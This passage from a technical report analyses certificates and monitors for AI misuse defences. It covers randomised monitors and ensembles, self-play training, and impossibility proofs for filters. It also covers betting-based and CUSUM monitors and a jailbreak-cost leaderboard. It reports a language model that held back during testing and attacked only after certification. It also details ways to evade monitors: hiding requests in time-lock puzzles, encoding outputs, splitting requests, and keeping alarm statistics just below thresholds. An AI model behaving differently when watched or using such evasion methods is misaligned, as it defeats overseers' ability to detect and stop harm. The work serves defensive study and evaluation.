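In the earlier Stackelberg example, the attacker committed to a strategy and the defender replied. Publishing a monitor reverses these roles, because attackers can study it after its release. The operator can publish the probabilities q as part of the system and keep each draw secret, like a cryptographic key. In a zero-sum game, publishing q does not disadvantage the operator, because the minimax strategy is already chosen for an attacker who knows q.

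When the operator and the attacker want different things, an announcement can even help the operator. Suppose a strong monitor can cover only one of two topics at a time, and attacks succeed only on the other topic. The operator loses 3 units from a successful biology attack and 1 from a successful malware attack. If the monitor covers biology with probability c, the average loss is 3(1 − c) from a biology attack and c from a malware attack. Setting c to 75% limits the expected loss to 0.75 units per attack, whatever the attacker wants.

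Now suppose attackers value both topics equally. If the operator announces c = 51%, the attackers choose malware, where they succeed 51% of the time instead of 49% for biology, and the operator's expected loss falls to 0.51. If both sides chose at the same moment, the equilibrium would have c = 50% and an expected loss of 0.75, so announcing the strategy helps. But if the operator has misjudged the attackers and they prefer biology, the expected loss at c = 51% rises to 1.47. A certifier should therefore report the minimax figure unless there is good evidence about what attackers want.

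*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) studies another game in which the two sides' interests differ, and there the defender's equilibrium mix also minimises the maximum loss. This isn't true in general, since the equilibrium mix in the two-topic example allows a loss of 1.5.

The operator may not know whether attackers have studied the probabilities. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes a class of security games in which this matters little. In these games, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, and a resource that can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it. Every optimal commitment is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds that this is often not true when an attacker can hit several targets, for example by asking several forbidden questions. It is therefore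 safer to assume that attackers know the probabilities.

### Randomised image classifiers

Most experiments on randomised defences use image classifiers, which an attacker fools by changing pixels slightly. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) model this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing images. They prove that the game has no equilibrium without randomness, because whichever classifier the defender picks, a different one would do better against the attacker's best attack on it.

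They also prove that, for any classifier, a suitable random mix with a second classifier has a lower worst-case loss than the first alone. The second classifier is the best response to the best attack on the first. In a small example, attacks succeed on eight points against the original classifier, on seven after retraining against attacks, and on 6.5 on average against an even mix.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a random mix of two classifiers labelled 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. The attack program had access to both classifiers and the probability of using each.

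However, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the problem was the attack program, which followed the average direction of the two classifiers' errors. If moving an image left fools one classifier and moving it up fools the other, a diagonal move of the same size may fool neither. Their replacement attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change to the image if it doesn't raise the mix's accuracy.

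For one type of network, the replacement attack lowered the mix's accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the single classifier's 45.7%. The mix did worse than the single classifier for all five network types and both measures of the size of a change. The second classifier was probably the weak point, since it had only ordinary training on attacked images. A mix can easily do worse than its strongest member, although *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that it can't do worse than its weakest.

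These results don't refute the theorem, which concerns an attacker who is penalised for changing inputs and a second classifier that is the best possible response to that attacker. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that minimax equality holds in this game when both players randomise, even though there are infinitely many possible attacks. But a developer still has to find a good mix of classifiers, and a weak attack can make a poor mix look good. The attacks that failed against SmoothLLM's noise may have been weak in a similar way.

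Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested the assumption that an attack evades only one classifier. They trained three classifiers to have different weaknesses, and each classifier resisted attacks on the others about 87% of the time. If an attack could fool only the classifier it targeted, a classifier chosen at random from the three would be right about 58% of the time. Under the replacement attack, accuracy was 14.9%, so single changes were fooling several classifiers at once.

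*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also warns that even when a defence has a very large number of random settings, an attacker can often build one input that works against a moderate number of them and find that it works against new ones too. If one of ten monitors is chosen with equal probability, an attack that evades three of them raises the success rate to at least 30%, and seven attempts then give a 92% chance of at least one success. If one attack evades all ten, V is 100% and randomness doesn't help.

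### Does an equilibrium make every reply safe?

A developer can train the model itself in a game against an attacker, instead of choosing among fixed monitors. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one language model to play both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to judge, and as the defender it answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges whether the request and reply were harmful and whether the defender refused, and both roles learn from these verdicts.

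Their theorem concerns an idealised version of this game. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe, helpful reply can score up to 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1.
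2. The defender could refuse everything and score at least 0.
3. The defender would therefore gain by changing strategy, which can't happen in an equilibrium.

In this argument, safety comes from the option to refuse. Self-play is a way to search for the equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

The proof also assumes that each prompt has a fixed reply, but language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the proof shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If half of a prompt's replies are unsafe and the other half score 1, the average is 0, which satisfies this bound.

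The theorem assumes an attacker that can send any prompt. In training, the attacker was the same model as the defender. It rewrote requests from one dataset and sent a single prompt instead of holding a conversation. If this attacker never finds a jailbreak, training doesn't reward the defender for resisting it. The judge also decides what counts as safe, so an equilibrium defender may give any harmful answer that the judge mistakes for harmless.

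The theorem's proof also does not cover the restricted game that Liu and colleagues describe, in which the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say that the theorem still applies word for word, but step 2 relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction is meant to rule out. The proof would instead need a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. Such a defender must already be able to tell the two apart, which is the hard part of building a monitor.

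The experiments are encouraging as evidence for the training method. These are attack success rates before and after self-play for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5:

| Test | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming (attacks over several turns) | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 30% → 15% | 31% → 19% | 22% → 11% |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 52% → 45% | 56% → 34% | 17% → 11% |
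| WildJailbreak (fixed adversarial prompts) | 87% → 54% | 86% → 49% | 74% → 37% |

The largest model still answered 97% of harmless requests written to look harmful, down from 99%. Training the same model only on fixed attacks lowered its WildJailbreak rate to 51%, compared with 37% for self-play, so an opponent that changes during training seems to help. One reason may be that self-play produces more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's.

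None of these models is close to the safety that the theorem describes. During training, the defender's replies to its own attacker became almost entirely harmless, yet X-Teaming still succeeded on two thirds of requests against the largest model. A certifier who reported the result against the training attacker would greatly overstate the model's resistance to other attackers.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

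Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. For those models, a better game or a longer training run can't produce a fast monitor that does this.

The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers assume that without knowing the primes, nobody can solve the puzzle much faster than by doing the squarings one at a time, even with many computers.

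Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. For example, let n = 77 = 7 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring 2 ten times and dividing by 77 leaves the remainder 16. Someone who knows the factors can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With large primes and a large t, the shortcut takes far less work than the repeated squaring.

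The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker uses these bits to write an innocent prompt. A text generator normally makes random choices between words, such as "please" and "kindly", and here the hidden bits make those choices. The result looks just like the generator's ordinary output.
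3. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. It therefore can't block these attacks without blocking innocent prompts too.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to carry the hidden bits, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The proof also uses a model built to decode and follow the hidden messages. The result therefore shows that no general method for building fast prompt filters works for every model, but an ordinary chatbot may not have this weakness. Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited flaws that once looked artificial, including one used in 2016 to steal over $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

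Two stronger versions of the result assume that the model cooperates with attackers through a cryptographic key. Even a filter that runs longer than the model then fails, as long as it can't break the encryption. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It shows that the hidden message can survive a given class of edits if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, can survive them too. A filter that rewrites more thoroughly might still remove the message.

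The theorem for fast prompt filters does not rule out several defences. A developer can use a filter with as much computing time as the model, or one that reads the model's internal activity, as Constitutional Classifiers++ does. Ball and colleagues question the first option, because a filter as capable as the model would itself need to be trustworthy.

A filter could also check the answer, which may be plainly harmful even if the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for output filters too, but they use a definition of harm made for the proof. They count an answer as harmful if it hides a puzzle whose solution is harmful, so a filter can recognise the harm only by solving the puzzle. This definition could fit a plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but not readable instructions for making a weapon.

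### Judging content by its meaning

An attacker can hide an answer from a filter by asking the model to encode it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues use this in *LLM Censorship* (2023) to argue that no useful filter can judge outputs by their meaning alone. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which code the user is using. They also require the filter to treat an encoded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it.

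For any permitted text x and any forbidden text y, the user and the model could have agreed on a code in which x stands for y. A filter that checks only x can't rule this out, so it has to forbid x as well. This applies to every permitted text, so the filter must allow everything or forbid everything.

This standard is so strict that even the word "yes" is suspicious. The argument also assumes that the filter sees only the output. The user has to describe the code to the model somehow, and a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer might detect it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover such filters, but they doubt that a filter can reliably judge instructions that work like a program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given non-trivial set. Strictly, this applies only to idealised computers with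 unlimited memory, but real malware detectors show that the problem is also hard in practice.

Their other attack needs no code. An attacker who wants a program that secretly records passwords can ask for an email inviting someone to download a file, a function that logs keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each request might pass the filter if made in a separate conversation, and the attacker then combines the answers.

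In the extreme case, a filter permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker asks the model to work out the forbidden answer and report one binary digit of it per conversation. An answer of 1,000 characters, at eight binary digits each, takes 8,000 conversations. This works only if the model computes the answer accurately every time and the prompts get past any input filter.

An attacker who doesn't know which parts a weapon needs can't ask for them separately, although the model may help with the plan too. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem. An operator can limit which users and data sources have access to sensitive functions, and monitor users across conversations. It can also permit only prompts and answers from an approved list, which is much safer but turns the model into something like a lookup table. Their results don't cover methods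 that read the model's internal activity.

### A statistical argument about the model itself

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) argues that jailbreaks are unavoidable even for a model trained to refuse. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as bomb-making, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. For each concept, the model has n possible answers, H of which are harmful, and a prompt counts as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p.

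They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but leaves them possible. They also assume that the attacker can reword the query to move the model's answer probabilities a distance ε towards the harmful answers. The chance that training produces a model the attacker can jailbreak is then at least

1 − γ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is roughly (H − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)). The number a is large when harmful answers make up much more than a share p of all possible answers. The number γ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible answer distributions.

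Suppose a concept has 10,001 possible answers, of which 121 are harmful, and p is 1%. Then a is about 2. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, a jailbreak exists with probability at least 99.9%. With γ = 100, the lower bound drops to about 87%. With γ = 1,000, it is negative and therefore uninformative.

The conclusion therefore depends on γ, which Su and colleagues don't measure for a real model. If training always produced models within a region containing one thousandth of the possible answer distributions, and all of those were safe and out of the attacker's reach, γ would be at least 1,000. Safety training is meant to confine models in this way, and with thousands of possible answers the region could be far smaller than one thousandth. The theorem explains well why jailbreaks are hard to remove when harmful answers remain possible, but calling them "unavoidable" is too strong.

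Su and colleagues use the argument to improve safety training. Such training usually keeps the new model close to an earlier one, which also preserves the earlier model's harmful answers. For harmful requests, they instead keep the new model close to how the earlier one replies when a safety reminder is added to the request. On the HarmBench benchmark, this lowered the average success rate of 11 types of attack from 42% to 37%.

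The theorem applies only to the model's own answers, so it doesn't rule out external filters. A filter could block harmful answers whenever the model produces them, even if safety training can't reduce their probability to zero. A developer could also try to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns the harmful answers that the theorem assumes it can give.

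## Certificates issued once and monitoring that continues

If filters can't stop every attack, a certifier also has to consider attacks that come after testing ends. An attacker who can tell when testing ends can wait until then to attack. Arms inspectors face the same problem because they can visit a site only a limited number of times.

### Inspection games

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic model by Dresher. An inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can count the visits and may break the rules in one period. The inspectee scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a violation during a visit, and 0 for obeying the rules throughout.

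Suppose there are three periods and one visit. The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first and second periods with probability 1/4 each, and in the third with probability 1/2. An inspectee who breaks the rules in the first period gains 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 on average.

An inspectee who waits for the visit and breaks the rules afterwards also gains 1/2, without risk. Half the time, the visit comes in one of the first two periods and leaves a later period free. Otherwise the inspectee knows the visit must come in the third period, and obeys. With one visit in 100 periods, waiting succeeds 98% of the time.

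Von Stengel also considers a game in which both sides would rather avoid a detected violation and the inspector commits to the visit probabilities in advance. The inspectee then obeys as long as any visits remain, but nothing prevents a violation after the last one. A certificate that ends all testing gives an attacker the same opportunity.

### Waiting for the certificate

Singh proves how much harm this allows. A trial is one task or conversation, and an event is a recorded failure, such as a successful attack. In each trial, an event occurs with probability p if the system is clean and v if it is under active attack. The certifier may use any test, including one that adapts or relies on secret random draws. The test must pass a clean system with probability at least 1 − γ, because otherwise the certifier could avoid all harm by never certifying anything. The certificate is permanent and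 allows H further trials without inspection.

The attacker does nothing until the certificate appears, then attacks in every trial. The expected number of extra events, compared with a clean system, is at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ).

The proof uses a coupling, which means running two processes on the same random draws:

1. Imagine two copies of the system, one clean and one with this attacker. Both get the same tasks and the same random draws, and the certifier uses the same random draws for both.
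2. The attacker does nothing during the test, so the certifier sees identical results. Either both copies get a certificate at the same moment, or neither does.
3. The clean copy passes with probability at least 1 − γ, so the other copy does too.
4. After that, the expected difference is v − p events per trial, or H(v − p) in total. Multiplying by the probability of a certificate gives the bound.

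With H = 1,000, v = 0.9, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the attacker causes 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.95 ≈ 846 extra events.

A stricter test doesn't change this number if clean systems pass it just as often. Singh calculates that telling a 46% event rate from a 45% one takes at least 22,942 trials on average, at error rates typical of the study. That test would measure the system's behaviour under testing very precisely, but the attacker would still cause 846 extra events afterwards. The certificate would be correct, because the event rate was low during the test.

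The timing of the certificate matters if the attacker can also act during the rest of the test period. Suppose a certifier plans 40 trials but stops checking once the system passes. If a clean system passes after ten trials, the attacker has 30 unchecked trials left and causes 27 events with v = 0.9. A test that always runs to trial 40 prevents those 27 events, even if the two tests pass clean systems equally often. Running the full test doesn't reduce the harm in the H trials after release.

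### How realistic are the premises?

The theorem requires that a dormant attacker leave no trace in anything the certifier observes, so matching the event rate isn't enough. An outsider with a jailbreak can easily leave no trace by not sending it. Leaving no trace may be harder for a model with a hidden trigger, since a certifier who can read the model's internal activity might find signs of the trigger before anyone uses it.

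The attack must also still work after the certificate is issued. The theorem takes v as given, but a red team might find the same jailbreak during the test, and the developer could fix it. Testing can therefore reduce later harm by finding weaknesses, even though a pass doesn't show that none remain. The operator can also lower v after release by limiting who has access to the system.

The attacker has to know when the test is over. A product's release usually makes this obvious, but Singh also tested an attacker that had to guess, a language model that saw a message before each task. The message had an 80% chance of indicating a review during the test and a 20% chance afterwards. The model's average estimate of the probability that the test was over rose from 7% during the test to 74% afterwards.

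The attacker caused 2.07 violations per eight-task deployment, compared with 1.41 when the messages were random. This difference is uncertain because some outcomes were missing. Counting them all in the least favourable way shrinks it from 0.67 to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero. Singh estimates that an attacker who knew exactly when the test ended would have caused about four violations. Hiding the certificate therefore seems to have prevented about half the harm, partly because the attacker sometimes attacked too early and failed the test.

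Attackers need little help to discover the strategy. In a simulation of robots working together, Singh gave GPT-5.6 Luna the certifier's rules and asked it to cause as many failures as possible after certification, without suggesting how. On one of the two tasks, it did not attack in the first 16 episodes, then attacked in all of the remaining 24. Another model refused to take part.

The last premise is that the certificate is permanent and nobody inspects the system afterwards. An operator can remove this premise by continuing to monitor the system and stopping it if the evidence suggests it is unsafe.

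### A randomised test of harm after certification

Singh measured the extra harm with AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, worked in a simulated bank. It passed all 48 separate tests with no attack. Singh then ran two continuations from each test, with the same four tasks in both, and activated the attack in one of the two, chosen at random.

Violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. One task without the attack timed out. If we count that timeout as a violation, the attack caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

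This is close to the theorem's prediction of 4 × 0.5 = 2 for an attack that works half the time. The experiment is good evidence that passing the test didn't protect the agent. It doesn't show whether a certifier could have noticed a dormant attacker, because the attack was absent during the tests.

### Evidence that the operator can check at any time

An operator who keeps monitoring checks the evidence repeatedly, and ordinary statistical tests don't account for this. If the operator runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of 100 independent batches of traffic, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

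A solution goes back to Ville, who in 1939 described statistical evidence as the wealth of a gambler. Suppose a clean agent causes violations in at most 5% of tasks. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is 50%:

- Each violation multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.5/0.05 = 10.
- Each task without a violation multiplies it by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.526.

The wealth is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results at a 50% rate divided by their probability at a 5% rate. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. A process with this property is called a martingale. If the true rate is below 5%, the gambler loses on average.

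*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the central result, now called Ville's inequality. If the clean rate is no higher than assumed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

1. Let the gambler stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.
2. The gambler can't expect to gain, so the average final wealth is at most 1.
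3. Wealth is never negative, so this average is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α. That probability is therefore at most α.

With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is $20. Two violations in the first three tasks trigger the alarm, because they raise the wealth to 10 × 10 × 0.526 ≈ $53.

Step 2 holds for any stopping rule, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that this is mainly because wealth can't be negative. The operator can therefore check after every task without increasing the false-alarm probability. The tasks don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a violation never exceeds 5%, whatever happened before.

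The operator should still fix the bets in advance. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality allows someone to look at the results and continue, but doesn't by itself allow changes to the later experiment or the bets. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a final date can use a threshold below 1/α, though the false-alarm limit may fail if monitoring continues past that date.

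### Betting on one rate or on many

The gambler above quickly detects an attacker who causes violations in half of all tasks, but is poor at detecting a more patient one. Suppose the attacker keeps the violation rate at 10%, twice the clean rate. In ten typical tasks, one violation multiplies the wealth by 10 and the nine other tasks multiply it by 0.526⁹ ≈ 0.003, so the wealth falls by about 97%. The gambler loses money because the bets assume a 50% rate, and 10% is much closer to the clean rate of 5%.

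In general, a gambler who bets on rate r loses in the long run if the true rate is below a/(a + b), where a = ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − r)) and b = ln(r/p₀). The reference rate, p₀, is the highest rate the operator accepts for a clean system. In this example the limit is 21.8%. An attacker at 10% has at least an 82% chance of never triggering the alarm, however many tasks there are. Over 100,000 tasks, that attacker causes on average more than 4,100 violations beyond the number expected at the reference rate.

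Singh's mixture monitor avoids this by dividing the $1 equally among H gamblers, where H is the number of trials planned. Their rates are evenly spaced between p₀ and 1. After t trials with K events, the total wealth is

M = (1/H) Σ (r/p₀)^K ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K), summed over the H rates r.

When M reaches 1/α, the operator revokes the certificate and permanently stops the system. If the system is clean, each gambler's wealth is a martingale or falls on average. The same is true of the total, so the chance of stopping a clean system is at most α.

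For H of at least 8, the number of events above the reference rate is at most

√(½H(log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

In outline, the proof is:

1. If the monitor hasn't stopped the system, M is below 1/α. No single gambler can then have reached H/α times their original stake.
2. One gambler's rate is very close to the observed event rate p̂. The logarithm of that gambler's growth is at least 2t(p̂ − p₀)² − ε.
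3. Therefore 2t(p̂ − p₀)² is less than log(H/α) + ε. Rearranging limits the excess, t(p̂ − p₀), to the square root in the formula.
4. The event that triggers the alarm adds at most 1.

These steps are arithmetic on the recorded outcomes and don't depend on how the attacker chose them. The bound therefore holds even if the attacker knows the rule, sees M after every trial, and uses this to keep M just below the threshold.

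For the patient attacker, the bound over 100,000 tasks is about 982 excess violations, less than a quarter of the average under the single gambler. For the 1,000 trials in Singh's theorem, with p₀ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 133, compared with 846 for a certificate with no monitoring. The bound also grows more slowly than the number of trials, rising only about elevenfold for 100 times as many trials.

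### The monitor against a live attacker

Singh tested both monitors on the simulated bank with p₀ = 0.05 and α = 0.05. A language model chose when to attack, knowing the exact rule and the current value of the statistic. Each setting had 48 runs of up to 24 tasks:

| Monitor | Runs stopped | Violations per run | Tasks executed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| One gambler, betting on 50% | 38 | 4.71 | 16.69 |
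| Mixture | 45 | 3.81 | 12.21 |

Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 further runs without attacks. The mixture monitor reduced violations by 68%, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced 6.1 violations. So about 5.9 of the 8.2 prevented violations didn't happen because the tasks never ran, and about 2.3 because the attacker held back.

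The mixture's advantage over the single gambler also comes from stopping sooner. Violations per executed task were slightly higher with the mixture, at 31% compared with 28%.

These averages don't limit what a better attacker could do. Singh calculates that a perfect attacker whose attacks work half the time would average 5.62 violations under the mixture monitor and 5.92 under the single gambler.

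The monitors have little time to act in short deployments. When Singh applied them to the recorded results of the four-task continuations, each reduced violations only from 2.00 to 1.56 per run. Even for 24 tasks, the square-root formula permits 12.4 violations above the reference rate, more than the attacker achieved with no monitor.

### Testing the bound on rare events

The formula is weakest for rare events, which are often the ones that matter most. Suppose a clean system fails once in 1,000 trials, and the operator plans 100 trials with α = 0.05. Then ε = 0.999/0.004 = 249.75, and the bound is

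√(50 × (log 2,000 + 249.75)) + 1 = √(50 × 257.35) + 1 ≈ 114.

This is more than the number of trials, so it guarantees nothing.

The monitor itself is much stricter than the formula. We can see this by calculating M directly for 100 trials:

- **Two events:** M is the average of (r/0.001)² × ((1 − r)/0.999)⁹⁸ over the 100 rates, which is about 2.2.
- **Three events:** M is the average of (r/0.001)³ × ((1 − r)/0.999)⁹⁷, which is about 68.

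Every trial without an event lowers M, so M would be even higher than 68 if the three events came earlier. The alarm threshold is 20, so the monitor always stops the system by the third event. It stops the system at the second event if that event comes within the first 47 trials, and at the first event if that event comes within the first six.

The formula is so loose because the proof uses ε to cover gaps between the gamblers' rates, and ε is much larger than it needs to be when p₀ is small. The formula is also loose in the 1,000-trial example, where it allows about 133 events above the reference rate but the monitor always stops the system by the 25th event. A certifier should publish the exact limit, which anyone can calculate from the monitor's rule.

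Three events may still be too many if each one is an answer that helps someone make a weapon. An operator could instead stop at the first event, a rule that needs no gamblers. Over 100 trials, this rule would have up to a 9.5% chance of wrongly stopping a clean system, about twice the mixture monitor's limit.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee limits the number of recorded events, so the operator needs a trustworthy record of outcomes. In the simulated bank, a program could check whether money had moved or a password had changed. With jailbreaks, as with online learning, the operator usually doesn't find out when an attack succeeds. If reviewers notice a random tenth of the successful attacks, a limit of 25 recorded events allows roughly 250 real ones. If the attacker can choose attacks that reviewers never notice, the guarantee doesn't limit the number of real events.

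The record also has to reach the part of the system that makes the decision. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) confirms 18 cases in software frameworks for language models and agents in which safety evidence or a detector's positive result never reached that part.

The stop must be permanent. If the operator investigates, finds nothing and restarts the monitor at $1, the attacker gets a new allowance of events. This requirement is a serious problem for a public chatbot, because few companies would shut down a service with millions of users after 25 jailbreaks, and an attacker could trigger a shutdown deliberately.

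The operator could monitor each account separately and close only the suspicious ones. An attacker with ten accounts would then have ten allowances, and up to 5% of honest users could lose their accounts. The method is better suited to an agent doing one job for one company, where stopping the agent affects fewer people and software can check the results.

The reference rate p₀ also needs to be close to the clean system's true failure rate, but not below it. If the operator sets p₀ at 5% but a clean system fails only 1% of the time, an attacker can cause 40 extra failures per 1,000 trials without exceeding the reference rate. If p₀ is below the true clean rate, the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

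Finally, the operator must be able to tolerate the harm that comes before the alarm. Stopping the system doesn't undo a bank transfer or take back dangerous instructions.

### Detecting a change from suspicious behaviour

When outcomes are invisible, an operator can monitor how suspicious each message looks. The usual method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in the 1950s. Each turn of a conversation gets a score ℓ, the logarithm of how much more probable that turn would be in an attack than in a harmless conversation. The running total is

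G_new = max(0, G_old + ℓ),

and the monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold.

CUSUM resets negative totals to zero, which stops an attacker from building up credit. If the scores are −1, −1, 2 and 2, an ordinary sum ends at 2, but CUSUM ends at 4. The mixture monitor lets attackers build up credit, because its wealth falls to about $0.01 after 99 trials without an event and must then grow about 2,000-fold to reach $20. But CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm in any long enough stream of ordinary traffic, so its guarantee concerns the average time until a false alarm, not the probability that one ever happens.

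Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay among rules with the same average time to a false alarm. Lorden had shown that this delay is approximately log(N)/D, where N is the average number of observations before a false alarm and D is the average score per observation during an attack. With N = 10,000 and D = 0.5, the delay is about 18 observations.

Both results assume that the attack has a fixed distribution. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows N and behaves close enough to normally to avoid detection. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to N instead of log N, so a real alarm takes about as long to come as a false one. In some settings, such an attacker has to do less damage per step, for example by sending only slightly more traffic than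 usual. A jailbreaker may not face this trade-off, because a politely worded question can get as much forbidden help as an alarming one.

Pratap and colleagues tested CUSUM on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which attackers split a harmful request into milder parts but didn't try to evade the monitor. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 (87.9%) of them. Its alarm rate was slightly lower for successful attacks (12.1%) than for failed ones (15.1%).

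CUSUM is optimal only if scores fall on average in harmless conversations and rise on average during an attack. Here each turn looked harmless, so the scores had no upward trend for CUSUM to detect. The failure was probably due more to the scoring than to CUSUM. Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM because the published monitor they were testing didn't specify how to combine scores. That monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual turns were more suspicious. Pratap and colleagues pooled results from a keyword scorer and a language-model scorer, so it is unclear whether one did much better than the other.

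In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared simple thresholds with monitors based on betting, and also found that the score matters greatly. The thresholds caught nearly all harmful replies when they used a classifier trained on similar data to spot harm word by word. With the general classifier Llama Guard, every monitor caught less than 80% of successful attacks in conversations with human red teamers.

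Applying the betting method to scores also weakens its guarantee. Singh's monitor needs only the reference rate, but a monitor of scores must estimate from labelled examples how likely each score is in safe and unsafe conversations. In tests on mathematical answers from a Mistral model, one such monitor exceeded its false-alarm limit at both the 5% and 10% settings, although it was supposed to be valid at any stopping time. The labelled examples must be exchangeable with later traffic, and an attacker can violate this condition by writing messages that the classifier scores as safe.

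## Claims about what a jailbreak costs the attacker

So far, the certifier's claims have limited how often attacks succeed or how many succeed before the operator stops the system. A certifier can also make a claim about effort:

> An attacker in class A has to spend at least C, on average, to find a working jailbreak.

C can be an amount of money, a number of hours or a level of skill. The claim can be useful even if everyone agrees that jailbreaks exist, because an attacker who would have to spend more than a jailbreak is worth will probably give up or try another model.

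A claim about what a jailbreak costs the attacker is hard to support with tests. If a red team breaks a system in seven hours, the fastest attack takes at most seven hours. That upper limit applies only to attackers with similar skills and tools, and a novice may need much longer. If a red team spends $10,000 and fails, an attacker with a better method may still succeed for $100. A lower limit therefore holds only for the set of attackers that the guarantee covers.

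### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, published *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. In it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated in detail the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a missing passage in a made-up technical book. The others strengthen or disguise it, for example by inventing earlier turns in which the model complied. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

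The team tested 1,500 combinations, which they call variants. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To count as universal against a model, a variant had to pass three stages in at least one domain:

| Stage | Harmful requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
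|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

The early stages save money and should lose few good variants. One that works on 75% of requests passes stage 1 about 97% of the time. These were the results:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
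| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |
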